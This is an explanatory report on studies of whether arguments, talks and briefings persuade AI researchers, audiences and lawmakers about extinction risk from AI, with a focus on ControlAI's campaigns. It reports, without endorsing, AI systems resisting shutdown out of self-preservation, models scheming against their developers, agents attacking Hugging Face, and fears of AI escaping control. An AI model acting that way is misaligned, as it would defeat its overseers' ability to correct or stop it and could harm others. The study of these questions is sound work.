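Less intensive conversations seem to have changed more minds. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences and found the other five through informal recommendations.

Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, because they could not pursue their goals afterward. This incentive is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents with different final goals to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as surviving or gaining resources.

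The researchers disagreed about both arguments. Some objected that designers would not give AI such goals, or that testing would catch faults before release. Others pointed out that humans don't reliably do what they should either.

Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of them and 82 answered. Of those, 51% (about 42 people) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (about 12) said it had led them to do something new at work. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as unaffected, about 43% of all the interviewees reported a lasting effect.

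This is an impressive result for one conversation, but "a lasting effect" could mean, for example, that a researcher became more worried, became less worried, or learned that the field of alignment exists. The researchers were also answering the person who had interviewed them, and the study had no comparison group.

Gates asked 58 people during the interview whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 said yes. That share overstates how persuasive the interviews were, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed. Still, months later, those who had said yes were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect, and nobody who had said no reported a new action.

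Stated interest in alignment research was a poorer guide to who would act. None of the people who later did something new at work had expressed such interest during the interview, so a campaigner who judged the conversations by how many researchers offered to help would have missed them all.

### An evening at Harvard

Soares spoke at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

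Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed attendees anonymously before and after the event. They asked how likely future AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%.

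The table groups these people by how much they said they had heard or read about the subject. It leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Estimate went up | No change | Went down | Mean change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
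| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew less about the subject were more likely to move towards Soares's view, and they also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between familiarity and people's estimates before the event, so lower starting estimates do not explain why newcomers were more likely to move.

Ten self-described experts are too few to show that experts resist persuasion. If each had been as likely to move up as the people who knew a great deal, there would still have been about an 8% chance that none of them did. Two of the experts moved down, but that is also weak evidence. The trend across the other groups is more informative.

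Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity with the subject only after the event. Hearing a surprising argument might have made people realise how little they had known, while those who heard nothing new might have felt more expert. That would strengthen the link between being new to the subject and being persuaded, even if what people knew beforehand made no difference.

The survey also had no comparison group and covered only half the attendees. The attendees had chosen to come to an evening event about a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although that question did not assume that companies would be unimpeded. They answered minutes after hearing Soares, and anonymous polling reduces but does not remove the pressure to agree. Soares also co-wrote the study and is president of MIRI, which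 wants a halt. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of the survey's limits, including its single speaker.

The event had less room to change what people wanted done, because 93% already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Neither survey included a question about a pause or a ban.

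### A few minutes of reading

Of these researchers, only Severin Field assigned arguments at random. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Participants rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, read a short passage, and rated the statements again. One passage was a sober account of the danger by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook. Others were a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and an older warning by Bill Joy about technology in general. The control group read a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction.

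Concern rose slightly, but Field could not show that any of the readings had an effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text if the groups were equal. A simple comparison of two groups that small would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale. The experiment would probably have missed a shift of about a quarter of a point, which Hoes and Gilardi found among ordinary readers. It therefore rules out a large change in experts' views, but short readings may still have a small effect.

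Field learned more from the answers people gave before reading. Their beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and agreed that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Experts who wanted AGI soon were much more likely than those who never wanted it built to think that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI.

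The two camps' views overlap. Of all the experts, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These people might be open to safety work even though they think campaigners exaggerate.

Many of the experts did not know the basic arguments. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which contradicts the results.) Those who knew it were somewhat less likely to believe that future AI would be a tool without goals (29%, compared with 41% of the others).

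Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from ignorance of the research than from disagreement with it. This is plausible, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, need to know the terms to do their work. The link between knowledge and concern was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had also spent about 80 hours on the subject without becoming much more worried.

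It matters to experts who wrote the argument they are reading. Gates and Collin Burns showed several introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The researchers preferred texts written by AI researchers for other AI researchers, and they disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Ajeya Cotra's and Joe Carlsmith's long, careful arguments that AI poses an existential risk did badly, though they are popular among people already worried about AI.

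But Gates and Burns asked people how much they liked a text, agreed with it and learned from it, not whether it changed their minds. A reader pointed out that Steinhardt's series spends little time on the danger and might have scored well because it claims little that anyone would dispute. An introduction can please its readers by leaving out the part they would resist, which is the same problem Soares sees in campaigning on milder issues.

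### Whether newcomers are easier to persuade

The results might be consistent if arguments persuade people who are new to them but rarely persuade those who already know them. Someone who heard an argument years ago has already taken it into account, so hearing it again gives them no reason to revise their estimate. The Harvard audience roughly fit this hypothesis, although seven of the 32 people who knew a great deal still raised their estimates.

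Gates's interviews only partly support it. About three-quarters of the researchers had already heard of AI safety, and about 23 had not. About 42 reported a lasting effect, so at least 19 of those must have already known of the field. But people can hear of a field without learning its arguments, and only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment. Gates saw some sign that the interviews had more lasting effects on newcomers but found it hard to tell. Having heard of either subject was almost unrelated to whether people said they had changed their minds during the interview.

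The tournament is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Only 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours on existential risk in the previous year, compared with 44% of the experts. Many of the superforecasters were probably seeing the detailed case about AI for the first time. They had months to consider it and a reward for accuracy, yet they barely changed their forecasts.

The superforecasters had not met the argument before, but they already had a settled way of judging predictions. They looked at how often similar things had happened and distrusted long chains of reasoning, which gave them an answer to it. Gates also found that researchers who thought AGI would never arrive hardly ever reported changing their minds. So the hypothesis probably needs a second condition: argument moves people who are new to it and who don't already have a firm method or belief to judge it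 by.

This revised version fits the studies better, but it was made to fit them, and none of them tested it. The studies in which many people changed their views had no comparison group, and the one with random assignment was too small to detect modest changes. Newcomers may also hold their opinions so loosely that any confident speaker could change them. If a sceptic had given the talk at Harvard, the same people might have left less worried. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's knowledge in advance, randomly assign them to hear a case for or against the danger, and ask their views again months later. Forecasters' panels since 2025 and repeated surveys of AI researchers track opinion for longer, but they cannot separate the effect of an argument from that of the news.

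The people in these studies also had little to lose by changing their minds. A few may have run a company or managed a fund, but none of the studies reports results for executives, investors or officials.

If the revised hypothesis is right, campaigners will gain little by repeating the argument that AI could cause extinction to heads of AI companies who, like Altman, already know it. Lawmakers look more promising, since Alfour reports that most of those he meets have never heard of superintelligence. But politicians have settled habits of judgment too, and a congressional office can't learn from an argument about AI whether a bill can pass.

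## Whether briefings win over lawmakers

ControlAI has briefed hundreds of lawmakers in several countries since late 2024. Its campaign has gone furthest in Britain, where it counts how many of the lawmakers it briefs go on to sign a statement.

### From a cold email to a signature

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave for ControlAI between September 2024 and February 2026. Lawmakers attended 126 of them, and only their staff attended the other 14. Members of the House of Commons (MPs) made up 42% of the sample, members of the unelected House of Lords (peers) 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

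García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, says her team started without contacts in Parliament. She first looked for lawmakers with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to people she had no connection with until they answered. She says nobody was angry and some thanked her. She estimates that 80–85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks, and one staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend most of their time on local problems, and many MPs were glad of 45 minutes with someone who could answer basic questions.

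Lawmakers have no reason to take a stranger's word that AI could cause extinction, so García Martínez first shows them the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called reducing that risk a global priority, and lets them read the names. She then explains that developers train AI systems without fully understanding how they work, and describes experiments in which models schemed against their developers. Some lawmakers suspect that the company heads are exaggerating to attract investors. She answers that people without that motive give the same warning, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks.

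She then asks the lawmaker to sign ControlAI's statement. Signatories repeat the 2023 warning, add that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". One lawmaker interrupted a briefing to ask what a lawmaker could do about the problem, and García Martínez now mentions possible actions earlier in her briefings.

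When ControlAI first showed the statement to several MPs and staff members, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 lawmakers had signed it. The prediction was wrong, whatever made them sign, and this supports Soares's view that campaigners are too timid about what politicians will tolerate.

### How support spread

García Martínez says the first signatures were the hardest to get because early supporters thought they were taking a bigger risk. Support then grew steadily from about 10 signatories to 40 or 50 as the team gave more briefings. After that, she says, it grew faster as supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and more voters used ControlAI's website to write to their MPs.

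ControlAI's figures partly support this. By mid-May 2025, after about six months of systematic briefing, one in three of the 70 or so lawmakers she had met had signed, or about 24. The total passed 100 in December and reached 125 by 5 May 2026. The campaign gained about 4 signatures a month at first, 11 a month in the second half of 2025 and 5 a month after that. Support grew faster from roughly the point she names, then slowed. The most willing lawmakers may already have signed, or the team may have shifted its attention to debates and legislation.

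Between May 2025 and February 2026, García Martínez gave about 70 more introductory briefings, while the campaign gained at least 76 signatures. Some lawmakers must have signed without a briefing or months after one. That fits her claim that lawmakers follow their colleagues, but also a general rise in concern about AI. She herself cites the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development as outside influences.

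### What the success rate measures

lgonza and a co-author evaluated the British campaign in May 2026. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. They declare this conflict of interest and say that ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. Some of their data came from ControlAI, and they conclude that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

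By their count, about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The figure excludes people who signed by email or before the meeting started, since the briefings can't have produced those signatures. But it also implies that many signatures came in other ways. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings. If each had been a first briefing for one lawmaker, 48.5% would be about 78 signatures, which leaves about 47 of the 125 unexplained. lgonza estimates that emails from voters produced only 5 to 10.

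The rate also covers only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting, and García Martínez doesn't report how many ignored or declined her invitation. lgonza puts the signatories at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. The lawmakers who agreed to meet may already have been worried. One peer who called for a ban on superintelligence in a January 2026 debate described a lifelong interest in the subject that began with a book, according to Hansard's *AI systems risks*. If ControlAI briefed someone like that, it could count the signature as a success even if the briefing hadn't changed the person's views.

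ControlAI would need a comparison group to find out how much its briefings add. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes how the political scientist Adam Zelizer created one by briefing about 75 American state legislators, each on four bills that he picked at random from a list of 16. ControlAI could brief a random half of the next 100 lawmakers who agree to meet, then ask all 100 to sign before it briefs the rest. If briefings raised the share who sign from 20% to 48%, a test of that size would detect the difference nearly nine times in ten.

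In one respect, signatures are better evidence than what lawmakers say in meetings. García Martínez points out that lawmakers are too polite to say a meeting wasted their time, so she looks for actions, such as signing, introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event.

But signing this statement commits a lawmaker to little. The sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said. "Binding regulation" could mean compulsory audits, and a member of the governing Labour Party who signs is in effect asking the government to do what it had already promised. Even someone who wants to race ahead could sign, as with the AI employees' letter of July 2026.

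### Eight other British campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any of them. They chose the eight for variety, so some are hard to compare with ControlAI. One collected pledges from voters and another from local councillors, while others built up groups of sympathetic MPs over many years. The table shows the three most similar campaigns. The monthly rates follow from lgonza's figures.

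| Campaign | What lawmakers supported | Duration | Lawmakers | MPs among them | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on AI | 16 months | 125 | about 46 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and nature bill | 5.5 years | 246 | 192 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on the European Union | 12 months | 87 | 87 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | Motion for a climate law | 3.5 years | 412 | 412 | 9.8 |

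ControlAI's high ranking depends on peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who make up almost two-thirds of its signatories. It recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. That matters because the House of Commons has the final say on most British laws.

The other campaigns had an easier start. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began, and 61% of the public wanted a referendum before the People's Pledge asked for one. The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth, had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament, compared with about three at ControlAI, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs in support. Signing a parliamentary motion is also a small commitment. ControlAI did well for a tiny team with an unfamiliar subject, but that doesn't show briefings work better than letters from voters.

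The Big Ask also gives some idea of how much support a law may need. It won over 64% of MPs, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008, three and a half years after the campaign began. ControlAI's 46 or so MPs are about 7% of the House of Commons.

### From a statement to a proposed ban

ControlAI sees the signatures as a first step towards the harder public actions Alfour has in mind. In 2026, some politicians went further than signing.

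In January the House of Lords held two short debates, both reported in Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the first by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity". In the second, three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for supporting him. In March a group of MPs led by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI had helped to draft the amendment, which would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but by early May the House of Commons had not considered it.

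In September, Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had written. The draft would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom, which goes much further than the statement. It is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual MP, not the government, proposed it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time.

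More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill. They also asked him to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November.

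The letter is better evidence for Alfour's plan than the statement is, because its signatories asked for a prohibition. At least one of them, the Labour MP John McDonnell, had signed the milder statement first. But the letter came out two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links the bills in Britain and the United States to growing fears that AI will escape human control. Politicians also risk little by backing a bill that has almost no chance of passing. The letter therefore doesn't refute the objection that lawmakers will support a warning but won't stop companies from earning large sums.

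The government's position changed during the year, though it never supported a ban. In February a minister promised to legislate "where necessary" and "without stifling innovation" (Hansard, *AI superintelligence*, 2026). When peers asked about AI legislation in July, the minister pointed to a bill to make regulation better for growth and to the work of the AI Security Institute (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

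On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point" and could come to do significant harm. He promised to make control of AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the four safeguards he wants countries to agree on. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

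Burnham did part of what the letter had asked, but ControlAI can't claim much of the credit. Downing Street attributes his warning to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before, and attackers using AI tools had just disrupted the department that pays welfare benefits. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by February, and the letter may have shown Burnham that MPs from several parties would support him. Outsiders can't tell how much the briefing or the letter mattered.

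### Briefings in Washington

Akash Wasil tried something similar in the United States before ControlAI did. In May and June 2023, while working for the Center for AI Safety, he emailed congressional staff who dealt with technology and had 50 to 70 meetings with them. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Wasil (under the pseudonym Orpheus) and hath, describes the results. He had expected staff to laugh at the idea of extinction, but most had no firm opinion and were eager to learn. Many found the danger plausible, and some were already worried.

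Very few intended to do anything about it. Typically, they were glad that someone else was working on the problem. About 10% of the offices were considering AI legislation, and Wasil met perhaps four people who cared a lot about extinction and could help move a bill forward. Two members of Congress met him through their staff. He thinks most of the trip's value came from finding those few allies.

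Wasil listed loss of control among several dangers, without making extinction his main subject, and later wished he had emphasised loss of control more. His results therefore don't show what a blunter briefing would have achieved. He also regretted arriving without a draft law, because many offices asked for one. García Martínez learned much the same from the lawmaker who interrupted her.

His meetings may also have missed the people who mattered most. He mostly spoke to junior staff, but much of the power in Congress lies with party leaders and committee chairs, who are harder to meet. Any count that gives every office equal weight also fails to show whether the briefings reached the most powerful people.

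ControlAI's American staff are more direct and ask for a global prohibition on superintelligence. By March 2026 they had briefed more than 90 congressional offices, according to Andrea (2026), who works for ControlAI. lgonza says they had met 18 members of Congress. ControlAI also reports that voters used its website to send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. These figures measure effort and don't show how many members of Congress agreed to support a prohibition, which would be the equivalent of the 125 signatures in Britain.

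ControlAI also refuses to support a moratorium on data centres, because a moratorium wouldn't prevent extinction. This is consistent with its belief in candour, but it means giving up a popular cause. Most of the Americans who voted on data centres in November 2026 opposed them, though mainly because of noise and electricity bills, as Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports.

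In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Andrea says this work led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, where ControlAI's staff and other campaigners testified. These early results show that lawmakers outside Britain will agree to meet, but they don't yet show that those lawmakers will vote for a ban. Andrea nevertheless takes the results as proof that the British method works elsewhere.

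Lawmakers have many other worries about AI, as a House meeting in April 2026 shows. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes the meeting, which brought together members of a subcommittee, AI executives and academics. One member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another about fake pornography. A third feared that an AI system with moral scruples might stop American forces from killing. Eric Burlison, a Republican, praised the industry and asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

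Eli Crane, another Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank for which Omaar had testified in 2023, said he didn't think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to pay for safety research. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits. So at least some members of both parties were willing to talk about catastrophe but didn't agree on what to do about it.

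Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who took part in the April meeting, later went much further. At the meeting she raised the military use of AI in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and its effect on the climate. In September she was among the original sponsors of the House version of Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, and after the November elections she called for a pause and a ban on the first day of the new Congress, according to The Standard. Nothing in the public record links this to a briefing, and she may already have held these views in April but chosen to talk about something else.

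Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, TechRadar reports. When Sanders introduced it, Cappelletti noted that Congress had struggled to agree even on much narrower rules for AI.

### What the industry can offer lawmakers

Several of the people García Martínez briefed told her that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

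The companies have far better access to ministers. lgonza and a co-author counted 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters in the British government's published records from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. The department responsible for technology held 314 of the meetings, or nearly five a week. In that department's meetings about AI, industry representatives outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind attended 37 of them, more than the 28 attended by all organisations outside the industry combined.

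lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that the comparison with ControlAI is not like for like, because ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, the members of Parliament who hold no government office. But focusing on backbenchers is also a weakness of ControlAI's campaign. The government controls most of the time in the House of Commons, so a minister can do more for a bill than dozens of backbenchers.

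The 530 meetings don't prove influence any more than the 125 signatures do. Ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain have their own reasons to invite them, and may have opposed strict rules before any lobbyist arrived. Meeting companies is also part of a minister's job. Companies don't always argue for speed. The people Burnham consulted just before he warned of a tipping point included two heads of frontier developers.

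American companies can put more pressure on politicians than a briefing can. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, although many of them must have worked on subjects other than AI. She also reports that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 elections through two super PACs. These committees have spent record sums against state candidates who support tougher rules, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). Even a state legislator who is convinced by a briefing could keep quiet for fear of a well-funded opponent.

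Axios describes a private group chat in which Democratic legislators from across the country share bill text and exchange information about lobbying. Unlike visiting campaigners, they can tell one another from experience what happened after they backed a rule.

### Emails to state legislators

The closest thing to a controlled test of these methods used emails instead of meetings. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the rest, the control, only described the think tank. The emails also presented AI as either a technological competition or an ethical issue. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on links to further material and who signed up for or attended a webinar. They had registered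 their study plan in advance.

Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two work equally well. These are relative increases, so if 5% of the control group had responded, for example, the response rates in the other two groups would have been 6.4% and 6.7%. An effect of that size is useful to an organisation that writes to thousands of offices, but most offices would still ignore the email.

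Both kinds of email did better in states with less experience of AI policy. Experts new to the argument also seemed easier to persuade. But Schiff and Schiff could not assign experience at random, and those states may differ in other ways. Legislators were as interested in the ethics of AI as in competition, so campaigners may not need to talk about winning a race to get a reply.

The study is a limited guide to ControlAI's work. Neither version of the email was about extinction. According to The Living Library, Schiff and Schiff ran the study in late 2021. That was about a year before the release of ChatGPT, and legislators probably received far fewer messages about AI then. Schiff and Schiff (2024) suggest in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that stories help legislators learn quickly, but a click doesn't show that anyone learned anything, let alone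 changed their position on a bill. The experiment tested only the first of the four things Alfour says a campaigner must do, which is to get a lawmaker's attention.

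## How politicians change their minds on other issues

On subjects other than AI, economists and political scientists have run experiments that measure politicians' beliefs, votes and the policies they adopt, not just clicks and signatures. These experiments are also much larger than the studies of AI experts. In one, a 45-minute presentation seems to have changed what some Brazilian towns were doing more than a year later.

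### Mayors who listened to research

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's national association of municipalities at its convention for newly elected mayors. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a session on raising local tax revenue, and did not invite another 937. About 38% of the invited mayors came. A presenter told them that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes on time, and described the trials that had shown this.

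Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which group each town was in phoned all the towns and reached 81%. Among towns that were not invited, 32% were using reminders. Attending the session raised a town's chance of using them by an estimated 10 percentage points. Tax officials gave much the same answers as mayors, which makes it less likely that mayors were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

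The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from just below zero to about 21 points. Because most of the invited mayors did not attend, only about four more towns sent reminders for every 100 mayors invited.

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial. Mayors already wanted more tax revenue and have considerable power to act on their own. Hjort and colleagues also concede that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked just as well.

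Their other experiment tested the effect of evidence more directly. In it, 764 officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then bid for the results of a real study, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they bid the equivalent of about $36. Those who saw a result moved their guess roughly a third of the way towards it, although about a quarter of the participants did not change theirs.

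The officials gave larger studies more weight, but not enough. A study in Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. Under some simplifying assumptions, a Bayesian would have given the Colombian result 11 times as much weight relative to their own prior guess, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times as much. They changed their estimates about as much when a study was disappointing as when it was encouraging, and they did not favour results that confirmed what they already thought.

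In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) did find a preference for good news. They recruited 400 people, mainly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Participants estimated how likely each possible effect of a programme on school enrolment was. They then saw hypothetical results that were better or worse than they had predicted, and estimated the likelihoods again. The results had narrow margins of error, wide ones or none shown.

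People changed their beliefs more when the results were better than expected than when they were worse, and they gave too little weight to the margins of error. Vivalt and Coville calculate that these two biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would. The person would also be too confident, with a 95% range 31% narrower than it should be. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers, but they started out more optimistic and more certain, even though they knew less about the programmes.

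If officials treat AI in the same way, those who hope it will bring growth will give too little weight to a worrying test result. The Brazilian results give reason to doubt that this bias is universal. Participants in both studies neglected uncertainty, which matters for AI because estimates of extinction risk are so uncertain. An official who hears that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% may treat the figure as a measurement. Vivalt and Coville found that people judged precision better when they saw a study's sample size instead of its margin of error.

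### When evidence contradicts an ideology

Neither experiment asked politicians to accept something that their party opposed. People may look for reasons to dismiss evidence that threatens a belief they care about, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether politicians do this by surveying Danish city councillors on whether public bodies or private companies provide better public services, an old dispute between left and right. The survey went to all 2,445 councillors in the country, and 954 responded.

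Some councillors saw a table of invented figures on how satisfied parents were with two schools. At one school, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were not, and at the other, 47 were and 9 were not. The second school did better, with 84% satisfied compared with 77%, but anyone who looked only at the number of satisfied parents would choose the first. Other councillors saw similar figures on road maintenance.

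When the table called the suppliers A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors chose correctly, and their political views made no difference. When the labels were "public" and "private", 84–98% of councillors whose ideology favoured the correct answer got it right, compared with only 38–61% of those whose ideology most strongly opposed it. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

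Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to help, reasoning that people can explain away one awkward fact but not many. In a further experiment, they gave councillors one, three or five sets of results comparing two providers of rehabilitation after surgery. Every set favoured the same provider by a similar margin. The table shows the share of correct answers among councillors with the strongest views on each side, estimated from the study's regression results.

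| Sets of results | Private provider better: councillor favours private | Private provider better: councillor favours public | Public provider better: councillor favours public | Public provider better: councillor favours private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 77% | 49% | 85% | 46% |
| Three | 91% | 42% | 86% | 44% |
| Five | 92% | 42% | 93% | 36% |

More evidence widened the gap between the two sides, mainly because councillors who liked the correct answer became better at finding it. Those who disliked it did slightly worse, but the drop could be due to chance. Of the four tests of whether more evidence strengthened the influence of ideology, only one was statistically significant. The results are therefore good evidence that extra facts failed to help the councillors who disliked the answer, but weak evidence that the facts made them more stubborn.

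The councillors knew the figures were invented, and they had nothing to gain by reading them carefully. Some may have drawn on their general knowledge of public and private services, although the question told them to use only the table. A sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes showed a similar bias, so the politicians' experience with complicated information did not make them less biased.

Baekgaard and colleagues suggested making politicians answer for their interpretations, because accountability had reduced various biases among students and other citizens. But such remedies may not work well, since Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found that politicians resisted attempts to reduce their bias more than the general public did.

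Dahlmann and Petersen, two of the Danish researchers, are more hopeful about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they point out that increasing evidence has persuaded millions of people that the climate is warming. They think few politicians can stay credible if they keep denying clear evidence for years. That may be too slow for campaigners who expect superintelligence soon.

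The Brazilian mayors learned from evidence and the Danish councillors often did not, most likely because no party had a position on reminder letters. Among AI experts, too, arguments seemed to move people who had no settled way of judging them. If this explanation is right, lawmakers should be easier to persuade about superintelligence now than after their party has taken a side, and a briefing full of test results will do little to persuade a legislator who already sees AI regulation as a left-wing cause.

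### What voters want

Politicians can also change their votes without changing their beliefs when they learn what voters think. In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special session on the governor's spending proposals, including a one-time tax rebate. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and gave a random half of the legislators the results from their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

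The experiment was small, because the legislature has only 112 members, and it covered a single session on a subject that few voters were following. A later analysis by Coppock suggested that the effect was almost twice as large, because legislators with similar views had passed the information on to each other. But in *Information Spillovers* (2016), Coppock reported an error in his code and withdrew that conclusion. After the correction, there was not enough evidence that the information had influenced anyone who did not receive it directly. García Martínez's impression that British lawmakers follow their colleagues may still be right, but this experiment no longer supports it.

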